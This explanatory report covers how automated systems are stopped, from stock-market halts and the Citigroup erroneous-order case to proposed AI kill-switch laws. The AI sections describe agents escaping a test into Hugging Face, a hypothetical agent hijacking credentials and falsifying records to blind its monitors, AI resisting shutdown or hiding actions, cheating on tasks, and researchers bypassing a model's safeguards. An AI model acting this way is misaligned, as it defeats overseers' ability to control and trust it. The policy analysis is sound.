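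The right length of a halt depends on who has to respond. In 2010, five seconds was apparently enough for programs to reset and for some buyers to return. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a joint advisory committee to the two regulators thought five seconds might be too short after a major news event. People need minutes, though fewer than they once did. The first halt in the 1988 rules lasted an hour. The exchanges cut it to 30 minutes in 1996, saying that technology had made it quicker to deal with a flood of orders, and to 15 minutes in 2012.

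Coordination was the weakest part of the system in March 2020. The share exchanges halted automatically, but CME staff had to stop futures trading by hand after hearing about each halt on a conference call. This took about a minute, during which roughly 4,400 contracts were traded. The delay did no obvious harm in 2020, but in the Flash Crash the E-mini lost 1.7% in about 15 seconds.

Reopening needs as much planning as stopping. CME now lets futures trade again five minutes before shares do, so that traders have a current price to go by when the share auctions begin. The Working Group also recommended that designated trading firms take part at least once a year in a test that includes sending orders after a simulated halt.

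### Systems that do not anticipate a stop

The magnet effect requires someone who knows about the stop and gains by acting before it. Power lines and web servers can't anticipate a stop, so engineers can set a limit close to normal use without provoking a rush. The people who use a system may still react, for example if customers who expect a payment service to close all try to pay at once. An AI agent that can read its own spending limit might also plan around it, but trading halts don't show how likely that is.

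The failures of measurement and coordination do apply to other automated systems, because they did not depend on what traders expected. The out-of-date index in 2015 would have kept any automatic stop that relied on it from working, and the 2024 fault would have disrupted any system that takes its limits from a single source.

Waiting can also help a market by itself, because buyers may turn up. Many systems lack this advantage. A short pause can work similarly in a computer system if the trouble is a feedback loop, such as a surge of retries, but it does nothing about a cause that persists, such as the flight plan at Swanwick.

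## What regulators require of operators before and after a failure

Trading halts apply to a whole market after prices have moved. Regulators also require individual firms to limit and stop their own systems, and they now expect banks and some technology suppliers to plan for outages. These rules mostly assume that some failures will happen. In its *Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* (2023), the SEC acknowledges that its rules for exchanges cannot guarantee flawless systems and are meant partly to help markets cope when technology fails.

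### Limits on brokers' orders

An American broker is legally responsible for every order that reaches an exchange under its identifier. By 2010 some brokers nevertheless let customers send orders straight to exchanges with no checks, a practice known as naked access. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives an example of the danger. If a faulty program sent 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and nobody noticed for two minutes, it would enter orders worth $720 million.

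The Market Access Rule, which brokers have had to follow since July 2011, ended naked access. A broker must check each order before it reaches the exchange and block any that looks mistaken or would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. With narrow exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks, so it cannot rely on a customer's assurances alone. The broker must review the checks at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

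The rule had applied to Knight Capital for over a year when the firm lost $460 million, so a yearly review and a signature evidently do not ensure that the required limits exist.

FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a guide from the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists problems its examiners have found. Some firms set limits too high for their business or exempted certain types of order. Others raised a limit temporarily without making sure it would return to its old value. Some relied on several systems and never considered the total across them. The list does not include how common each problem is, so it cannot show whether compliance has improved.

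### Regulation SCI for exchanges

Regulation SCI, adopted in 2014, covers exchanges, clearing agencies, larger alternative trading venues and the companies that combine market data. It replaced a voluntary programme after several failures, including the Flash Crash and technical problems that delayed trading in Facebook's newly listed shares. According to the text in the eCFR's *Regulation SCI* (2014), the US government's online rulebook, an operator must:

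- test its systems and any changes before using them, and review its compliance every year;
- keep backups in different places, designed to restore critical systems within two hours of a wide-scale disruption and trading by the next business day;
- test its recovery plans with important members at least once a year, in coordination with other operators;
- tell the SEC immediately about any significant failure, send a written account within 24 hours, and later estimate what others lost.

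Exchanges coped well with the record trading of March 2020, and the SEC notes that some observers gave Regulation SCI part of the credit. This is plausible, but exchanges also had years to improve their technology for other reasons. The faulty price bands of June 2024 came from a kind of system the regulation classes as critical. The regulation did not prevent that failure, but NYSE resolved it in little over an hour.

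Large brokers can also disrupt markets, as Knight did, but they are not covered. The SEC proposed in 2023 to include the largest ones. Proskauer's *SEC Withdraws Fourteen Rule Proposals* lists that proposal among those the agency later dropped. Weil's *SEC Withdraws Rule 14a-8 and Other Proposed Rulemaking* dates the withdrawal to 12 June 2025.

### The European kill function

European rules are more detailed about what a trading firm must build. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which Britain kept after leaving the EU, requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately. To cancel orders selectively, the firm must know which program and which trader or client produced each one. It also needs a policy for using this kill function and a way to manage the positions it is left with.

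Other requirements apply before anyone uses the switch. Firms must limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages they send. A program must stop automatically after repeating a strategy a set number of times, and stay off until a designated person turns it back on. Such a counter would probably have stopped Knight's router. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event, and someone independent of the trader must also be watching.

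Firms must also test their programs away from live trading and check every year that their systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. They must assess their own compliance annually, have any internal audit department check the report, and fix any problems found.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a British public holiday, a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the box for quantity instead of the box for value. The system treated this as 58 million units of a share index priced at about $7,700 each, and created orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial markets, describes what happened to the orders at each control.

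| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Fixed limits blocked orders for single shares | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system rejected orders | 7 | $7 billion |
| Algorithm received the rest | 284 | $189 billion |
| Controls suspended orders during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders that no control suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

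The trader cancelled everything 14 minutes after trading began. By then, the broker had sold $1.4 billion of shares. An index of European shares fell to just over 4% below its previous close within the first five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million.

The controls stopped 94% of the basket's value, but the $24.6 billion that no control suspended was still over 400 times as large as the sale the trader intended. The trading system rejected $7 billion because data were missing and markets were closed for the holiday, not because the orders were too large. Actual sales stayed so low mainly because the chosen algorithm spread its selling over the day to get a good price. A faster algorithm could have sold far more in the same 14 minutes.

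The most important missing limit was a block on baskets above a set total value. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the bank had not extended it to London. The London system limited only the value of each stock in a basket, to $2 billion, which was 34 times the value of the whole intended basket.

Several of the other layers failed for related reasons. A data feed was down, so the system used a price of −1 instead of the real one. The trader checked the basket's value, saw −58,000,000, and mistook it for the intended amount. The missing data also removed the total from a warning that should have shown it. That warning was one of 711 in a pop-up window that displayed 18 at a time and let the trader override all those that were not absolute blocks. A final window showed the correct remaining total, $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". This confirmation was a weak independent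 check because the trader had just dismissed hundreds of warnings.

Human monitoring also failed. The team that normally monitored these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts. A second team's software had filtered out most of the suspensions, and that team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders. The trader noticed the problem while checking the trading desk's overall position, and needed several attempts and about three minutes to cancel the orders. A control that suspended trading when a share's price moved too far was also too weak, because staff had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020 and never reviewed the new level.

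### Warnings before the order

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks, began raising concerns about the broker's controls in 2018. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), internal auditors found in August 2020 that nobody monitored whether traders were right to override warnings, and said that this could let mistaken orders through and disrupt markets. In March 2021, the broker responded to a PRA request by identifying weaknesses under all 11 headings it was asked about and listing 59 things to fix.

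The firm fixed most of the problems its auditors had found between 2018 and 2022, but not in time. It added the missing basket limit within 11 days of the mistaken order, so the earlier delay probably had more to do with priorities than with engineering. The PRA had identified the right general area, but its letters did not make this repair urgent.

The firm had also had a warning about the risk of changing controls. In January 2021 its engineers switched off a duplicate check, and a software bug switched off three others, including one meant to stop repeated orders. That May the system generated over a million orders for a client in a single share, at about 600 a second. An exchange noticed before the firm did, because the firm's own monitoring depended on one of the disabled controls. Testing after every change is meant to find hidden faults like this.

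In May 2024 the FCA fined the broker £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, each after a 30% discount for settling. Together the fines exceeded the trading loss. They may encourage other firms to check their limits, but a firm that expects to be fined only after a visible accident still has less reason to fix a fault that has caused no harm.

### What British and European reviews found

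The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. The FCA looked at their latest self-assessments and supporting documents, asked for more data and met the firms. All ten had adequate checks on orders before they reached the market, and self-assessments had improved since a similar review in 2018.

The weaknesses were mostly in how firms managed and tested these checks:

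- Some self-assessments left out parts of the rules altogether, such as outsourced technology.
- Some firms had not recorded who was responsible for a control, or who could operate a particular program.
- Simulations at some firms were unsophisticated or covered too few market conditions.
- Some compliance staff did not know enough about the programs to challenge the people running them.
- Firms that used other companies' programs sometimes did not understand how those had been developed.

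The review gives hardly any numbers, so "some" could mean two firms or six. It also relied heavily on what firms wrote about themselves. *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA's reply to a freedom of information request, adds that the regulator made two firms formally attest to their progress.

European regulators ran their own review in 2024, prompted by the 2022 crash in Nordic markets. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), reports that most firms had built in pre-trade checks, but practices differed and were not always robust. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a major change that nobody has tested.

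### How long a service may be down

Britain's financial regulators require firms to set *impact tolerances* for disruptions such as the failure of a bank's payment system. A firm identifies the services whose loss would seriously harm customers or markets, and sets the longest tolerable disruption to each. It then works out which people, systems and suppliers each service depends on, and tests whether it could recover in time from severe but plausible events. The rules took effect in March 2022, and since the end of March 2025 firms have had to be able to stay within their tolerances.

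The advantage is that the question does not depend on what causes the failure. These rules do not apply to air traffic control, but the British failure of August 2023 shows how they would work. The system stored four hours of flight plans, so four hours would have been a natural tolerance. The engineer who could do a full restart arrived more than three hours after the failure, which left very little time. A planner could have seen this problem beforehand without foreseeing that two waypoints with the same name would cause the failure.

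The requirements are weakest where they let firms choose their own tolerances and scenarios. A bank could set a generous tolerance or test only scenarios it can handle, and outsiders could not easily tell because firms rarely publish the results.

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies to manage technology risks, test their systems, report major incidents and keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Many firms depend on the same few suppliers, but no firm can see this from its own contracts alone. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), regulators used the firms' registers to identify suppliers important enough to oversee directly.

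The European Supervisory Authorities named 19 critical ICT third-party providers under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) in November 2025. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* says they include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* expected supervision to begin in 2026 with about 30 supervisors, and stressed that financial firms remain responsible for their own risks.

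The supervisors can demand information, inspect suppliers' premises and make recommendations, according to Infrastructure Brief's *ESAs designate IBM critical under DORA*. If a supplier ignores a recommendation, national regulators can, as a last resort, make financial firms stop using the service. That threat is hard to carry out, because moving a bank off its cloud supplier quickly could cause the outage regulators want to prevent. Inspections may prove more useful, especially if they reveal dependencies such as the AWS login method that relied on Virginia from every region, but there is no record yet to judge by.

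### Learning from accidents in aviation

Financial regulators usually investigate a failure to find out whether a firm broke the rules. In aviation, a separate body investigates, and under international rules the investigation's sole purpose is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. It cannot enforce its recommendations. Courts may not use its reports as evidence in claims for damages, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate.

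This approach also tends to be faster. Aviation investigators normally issue a preliminary report within about a month, but the official accounts of Citigroup's order took two years to appear. Another firm with the same gap in its limits could have used that information much sooner.

Aviation also has a system for reporting incidents in which nobody was hurt. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. Since 1976, American pilots, controllers and others have been able to report such incidents to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. The FAA generally does not penalise someone who promptly reports an unintentional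 violation, though this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

The effect of reporting on flight safety is hard to measure. Accident rates have fallen a great deal, but engines, training and navigation improved over the same decades. The United States also began requiring airliners to carry devices that warn pilots of approaching ground at about the time the reporting system started. The number of reports is also a poor measure, since it can rise because flying has become more dangerous or because people have become more willing to report. Individual cases like the two at Dulles are better evidence, because they show which information was missing and who needed it. Downer attributes aviation's record to long experience with designs that change little. This indirectly supports reporting, since experience helps engineers only if they hear about it.

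Information does not help if nobody acts on it in time. Investigators published initial findings within a month of the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, but airlines kept flying the model, and a second one crashed in March 2019.

### Objections and replies

Critics say this kind of oversight produces paperwork, because a firm can complete its yearly assessment, sign the certificate and still lack an essential limit. They are partly right. The PRA found that Citigroup's broker had tested its systems one at a time and never followed an order through all of them, although the firm's assessments and audits did identify real weaknesses. Regulators could improve oversight by asking a firm to send an absurdly large order through a test copy of the whole chain and show them where it stops. Such a test would very probably have exposed the missing basket limit.

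Regulators may also lack the staff to understand what they oversee. Only about 30 supervisors are responsible for 19 of the world's largest technology suppliers, and the PRA twice made Citigroup's broker bring in outside experts to review its systems. Hiring more engineers would help, but regulators compete for them with the firms they supervise. Demonstrations would also help, because it takes less expertise to see whether a switch works than to judge a description of it.

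A third complaint, that rules address only the last failure, is partly right. Regulation SCI followed a series of exchange failures, and European regulators checked firms' limits after the crash of 2022. However, the SEC proposed the Market Access Rule in January 2010, before the Flash Crash and more than two years before Knight's loss. The rule could apply to a failure like Knight's because a cap on orders works whatever the cause, which also keeps it from going out of date as soon as a rule that names a specific fault.

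Uniform rules could also make firms fail in the same way. If every firm had to stop trading at the same price, they would all withdraw at once, much as many did voluntarily in 2010. The European rules mostly avoid this by prescribing the kinds of limit and letting each firm set the numbers. ESMA now wants more consistent practice, which would help the weakest firms but could reduce useful variety if it extended to the thresholds. The problem is subtler under Regulation SCI, which treats an operator's policies as reasonable if they follow recognised industry standards. Operators that rely on the same standard may therefore share any gaps in it.

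## Laws and proposals for shutting down AI systems

European trading firms must be able to cancel all their orders at once, but few laws require anything similar of companies that run AI. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to be able to stop one. Three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to the AI system itself while it is running. None of the 40 fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may start again.

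Perez also studied how often anyone stops a harmful AI system in practice. Two language models from rival companies each classified about 1,400 entries from a public database of AI incidents, and Perez resolved their disagreements by fixed rules. AI was central to the harm in 1,213 incidents, and in 80% of those nothing interrupted the AI. Of the 241 stops, 76 were companies' own decisions, 58 came from government agencies, 41 from courts, 34 from platforms or cloud providers, and only 32 from a technical cut-off inside the system.

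In 632 of the incidents without a stop, a stop was possible in principle, but someone lacked the legal authority or the technology. Authority was missing in 506 of them. This suggests that new legal powers would help, but the result depends heavily on Perez counting deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap. For systems that act with little supervision, the technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases, and a power to order a stop is of little use if the company cannot carry it out. Most of those 30 cases involved vehicles and robots, and only six involved software agents, so the evidence about agents is thin.

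### Where to stop an AI service

An AI agent needs chips in a data centre, a network connection, access to a model, and software that lets the model use tools. Someone could interrupt it at any of these levels. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, November 2026), an analysis from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that whoever controls a level may be neither the AI's developer nor its owner. It also distinguishes narrow stops from broad ones, which tend to disrupt more people unconnected to the incident.

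The Brown University paper *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) lists who would have to act at each step and what could go wrong. The table combines this list with examples of narrow and broad stops.

| Level | Who can act | Narrow and broad stops | Why a stop may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's software and accounts | Developer, cloud provider | Revoke one password, or all of them | The agent has credentials nobody knows about |
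| Model access | Developer | Suspend one customer, or withdraw the model | Copies run on computers the developer does not control |
| Network | Internet carriers and exchanges, building operator | Block one address, or many | One missed connection is enough |
| Data centre | Data centre operator | Disconnect one chip, or the whole site | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Electricity | Utility, grid operator, government | Cut off the site | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

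The right level of shutdown depends on the incident. If a customer is misusing a hosted model, the developer can block that customer without affecting others. If an agent has escaped without its operator noticing, several companies may have to act together, and they first have to find it. Even OpenAI was slow to do this on its own machines. Feldgoise and colleagues therefore want officials to establish where an incident comes from, which way of stopping it would cause the least disruption, whom to call, and how to check that the shutdown worked.

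The think tank CNAS (2024) describes a hardware mechanism for stopping specialised AI chips in an emergency without anyone having to reach them. Each chip would need a licence key that its maker or a regulator renews periodically, and would stop working if the key were not renewed. With monthly keys, a chip could run for up to a month after the decision to stop it. Shorter renewal periods would stop chips sooner but make renewals a possible source of common-cause failure, since a fault at the issuer could shut down every chip it licensed.

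### Two models withdrawn in June 2026

In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to disable two of its AI models. On 9 June the company had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it received a letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June ordering it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. An official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, while keeping its other models available.

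The two sides disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and gotten it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who said the method made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the government has not published a specific finding that would let outsiders check it.

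The legal basis was also uncertain. Rozenshtein thinks the department probably relied on export regulations that let it impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, by letter. Nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before. The controls most clearly cover a model's weights, which are the numbers that anyone with enough computing power could use to run a copy. But customers who use a model over the internet never receive the weights, and it is unclear whether remote use counts as an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that members doubted whether existing law covered it.

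Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. In a letter described by DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to commitments from Anthropic, including one to look for security problems proactively.

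The shutdown worked well technically. A company that runs a model on servers it controls can withdraw it from a very large number of people in one evening. But the shutdown was much less precise than the order required, because Anthropic had not prepared a way to suspend users by nationality. The conditions for restarting emerged only through negotiation.

### What users lost

The best evidence of the effect on users comes from *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026). Hua followed 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 during the three days it was available, and compared them with 8,908 who used Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 and never used Fable 5. Hua measured the share of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that projects accepted within seven days.

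While Fable 5 was available, 82% of the first group's pull requests named it. That share fell to 0.9% during the suspension, when most named Opus 4.8 instead, and rose only to 27% in the two weeks after access returned. After adjusting for changes in the comparison group, the acceptance rate was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 available than without it. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.4 to +4.3 points, so the true effect may well have been zero. The programmers opened slightly more pull requests per day during the suspension than before the release.

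The acceptance rate is an insensitive measure. About 93% of these programmers' pull requests were already being accepted before Fable 5 came out, so a better model could raise the rate only slightly. In a sample that Hua examined, 95% of pull requests had been accepted by their own authors. A programmer could have spent longer on a change, or written worse code, without affecting the result.

The circumstances were also unusually favourable. The consultancy Gartner notes that the model had been available for only three days, which limited the immediate effect on organisations, and Forrester's *Total Recall* explains that most companies had not yet built the models into their products. Users also had a good substitute from the same company. CEPA, a think tank, argues that the order hurt people who defend computer systems against attack. This is plausible, since Anthropic describes Mythos 5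 as better than any other model at finding vulnerabilities, and Hua's study did not look at that group. The episode is reassuring about withdrawing a new model while an older one stays available, but it provides little evidence about shutting down a service that hospitals or banks have used for years.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would give the government a dedicated power to order that AI systems be shut down. The bill would work mainly through rules written by the Department of Homeland Security.

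| Subject | Provision |
|---|---|
| Companies | Those that offer a covered system to others, for example as a hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year |
| Systems | Those whose development used computing power worth over $100 million |
| Required capabilities | Stop the model from running, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, shut the system down |
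| Incident report | Within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident |
| Appeal | To the Secretary of Homeland Security within 48 hours, to a federal appeals court within 60 days |
| Penalties | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions |

The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures when there is a credible risk of an incident. A company might slow the model down, disable one of its abilities, or move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. The programmers in Hua's study in effect did the last of these when they went back to Opus 4.8. Before choosing, the department would have to consider whether those measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

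The Secretary could order a stop after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that one of the following had happened outside structured testing:

- the system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it behaved in a way its developer or operator did not intend, and killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage;
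- it concealed an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions without permission.

Only the second trigger has a minimum level of harm. Read literally, the third covers a coding agent that hides a harmless shortcut from its monitor, and the fourth covers an agent that cheats on a task. The government's response would have to be proportionate, so a full shutdown for such behaviour is unlikely, but companies would still have to report it. If agents cheat in practice at rates close to those in laboratory experiments, the department could receive far more reports than its staff can read.

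In other respects the triggers are too narrow. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Ted Lieu's office, presents the bill as a response to both the June withdrawal and OpenAI's escaped agents. But OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test, and a company could argue that the testing exemption applied even though they had left the controlled environment. In the June case, a person had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and nobody had shown any harm or that the model had an unintended goal. The published text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion, which may explain why it fits that incident poorly. Congress could fix the testing exemption by stating that a test stops being exempt once it affects an outside system.

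An order would also require that an incident "has occurred", so the government could not use this power to stop a system that was clearly dangerous but had not yet met any of the triggers. Requiring evidence of an incident protects companies from speculative orders, but a fast-spreading failure may do most of its harm before an order is issued. The 15-day reporting deadline could also let reports arrive too late. OpenAI's agents spent only three days inside Hugging Face's systems. American exchanges, by comparison, must tell their regulator about a significant failure immediately.

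A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check compliance by inspection or other means. The penalty for ignoring an order is substantial, since a company that only just meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from the system. But the bill sets no expiry date for an order and lists no conditions for restarting.

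Congress had not enacted a law on shutting down AI systems when Perez published in October 2026, and bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The proposals that Feldgoise and colleagues discuss include a Senate bill, S. 5417, and a House bill from Representative Thomas Kean. The proposals differ on whether officials could order a company to use its shutdown switch.

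### California, the EU and Britain

California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain AI models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. On 18 September 2026, Newsom issued an executive order to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch. A lasting duty on private companies would probably still need a statute. The only binding stop requirement Perez found in Californian law is in the state's AI Transparency Act, and it is much narrower because it concerns a customer's licence to use a system.

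The EU AI Act requires that a person overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that stops it in a safe state. The organisation using the system must suspend its use in some circumstances, and providers must report serious incidents to the authorities.

European authorities cannot operate the stop button themselves. Perez explains that their powers concern whether a system or a general-purpose model may stay on the market. Withdrawing a model that customers use over the internet would probably shut it down for European users. Withdrawal would be less effective against an agent already running on a company's own computers, which only the company would be entitled to stop. The American bill takes nearly the opposite approach. It would create a direct power to stop the systems of a few very large companies but place no duty on the many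 organisations that use them.

Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reports that the British government has refused to create a kill switch, along with the argument that Britain would remain exposed to systems built in the United States. A British switch would not stop a model running on American servers, but Britain could still cut off data centres on its own territory or block a service at the network level. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so dangerous copies can run outside the country that built them. The June withdrawal also shows how much British users already depend on stops that other governments order.

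### Who decides, and on what evidence

The legal scholars Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that proposals for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off, and when this would be justified. The June order supports their objection, because its legal basis was disputed and the letter gave no details of the security concern. Rasser (2026) also argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government lacks a standard process for evaluating such risks and proportionate remedies for them.

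The AI Kill Switch Act addresses part of the objection by naming the official who decides and listing milder measures, but its triggers are still vague. Precise triggers may miss a dangerous system that does something nobody listed. Regulators could combine precise and broad triggers, with automatic consequences for events that are easy to verify, such as interference with a shutdown, and a duty to publish the reasons for decisions in all other cases.

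People with clear authority to stop a system may still not act. Perez describes an accident at a Massachusetts underground station in February 2026, when a man's clothing caught in an escalator. Riders passed for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone was allowed to use, and he died ten days later. Pressing the button required no expertise, but staff overseeing an AI system also have to judge whether unusual behaviour is dangerous. A rule like OpenAI's, which makes a pause the default, therefore matters even more.

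### Cutting the power

People often suggest cutting the power as a last resort if an AI company cannot or will not stop its system. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully do this quickly. If companies did not act voluntarily, the realistic route would be a court order, which takes time. Even a swift order might not work, because in two recent events backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

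Colgan and colleagues' main example is an agent that a medium-sized firm has built from a licensed model and runs on rented computers. The model's original developer has no control over the agent. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, creates new credentials for itself and sends the firm false records, so the firm's own monitoring shows nothing wrong. By then, the earlier steps have all failed for related reasons. They stress that a capable system pursuing its own ends would try to cause these failures, so they would not be a run of bad luck.

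The example is hypothetical and assumes that the agent stays in one identifiable place. If an agent could copy itself to other computers faster than people could find it, cutting the power to one site would probably achieve little. The difficulty of cutting the power is a reason to spend more effort on the earlier levels, where a stop is quicker and less disruptive, and to settle beforehand which court or official could order a data centre to shut off its power, including its own generators.

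### Copies beyond recall

Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and the developer cannot switch it off. The AI Kill Switch Act would do little about this. It covers companies that provide AI as a hosted service or in a similar way, and the revenue threshold would exempt most small firms that run downloaded models. When updating the Act's definitions, the Secretary would have to consider how companies make their weights available, but changing the definitions cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

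After a model's weights are published, authorities could act against individual copies through the data centre or the network, if they could find them. This might be worthwhile for a few large operators, but not for thousands of small ones. The last reliable opportunity to stop such a model is before publication, so testing and the decision to release matter more than they do for hosted models. This limits what a kill switch can achieve, but one could still be useful for systems that exist only on their developers' servers.

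### Harm to the people who depend on AI

In *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, McEachran (2026) warns that a kill switch could disrupt daily operations around the world and advises organisations to plan for a shutdown.

Whether the disruption from a shutdown is acceptable depends on the probability of the harm it prevents. Suppose withdrawing a widely used model costs its customers $20 million a day, or $380 million for a 19-day shutdown. If there is a 1% chance that the model would otherwise cause a $50 billion catastrophe, the shutdown is worthwhile because it prevents an expected loss of $500 million. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss prevented is only $50 million, less than the shutdown costs. Officials will rarely know this probability accurately, but they can reduce the cost of a mistaken shutdown by keeping an older model available and reviewing the evidence every few days.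 In this example, a two-day shutdown costs $40 million, which would be justified even at the lower probability if two days were enough to find and fix the problem.

### Abuse of the power

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government now has a kill switch for American AI companies whenever anyone reports a vulnerability. The concern is reasonable, because every complex program has vulnerabilities. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly did not plan to apply such controls to other models with similar abilities, and that Anthropic was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. The defence secretary publicly celebrated the order. A political motive is hard to rule out when the procedure has no published standards, though this evidence does not prove one.

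According to Lawfare, much of the EU's effort to rely less on American technology comes from concern about American power, including the power to cut off access. A statute that made shutdowns fairer to American companies would not necessarily reassure foreign customers, who would have no say in the decision.

The government has already shown that it can force the withdrawal of an AI system without a dedicated law. The AI Kill Switch Act would add a report to Congress and a right to judicial review, but officials could still use export controls instead. Anthropic objected to the June order but supported a power to block unsafe AI systems through a fair and transparent process set by statute.

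The proposed appeal procedure offers limited protection. A company would have to ask the official who issued the order to reconsider it, and if the official did not reply within five days, the request would count as refused. The order would stay in force throughout the appeal, which is sensible in an emergency because a dangerous system could otherwise keep running. But the bill sets no deadline for the court, so a mistaken order could last for weeks before a judge ruled on it. If orders expired after a week or two unless a court extended them, the government could still act quickly but would have to show its evidence soon afterwards.
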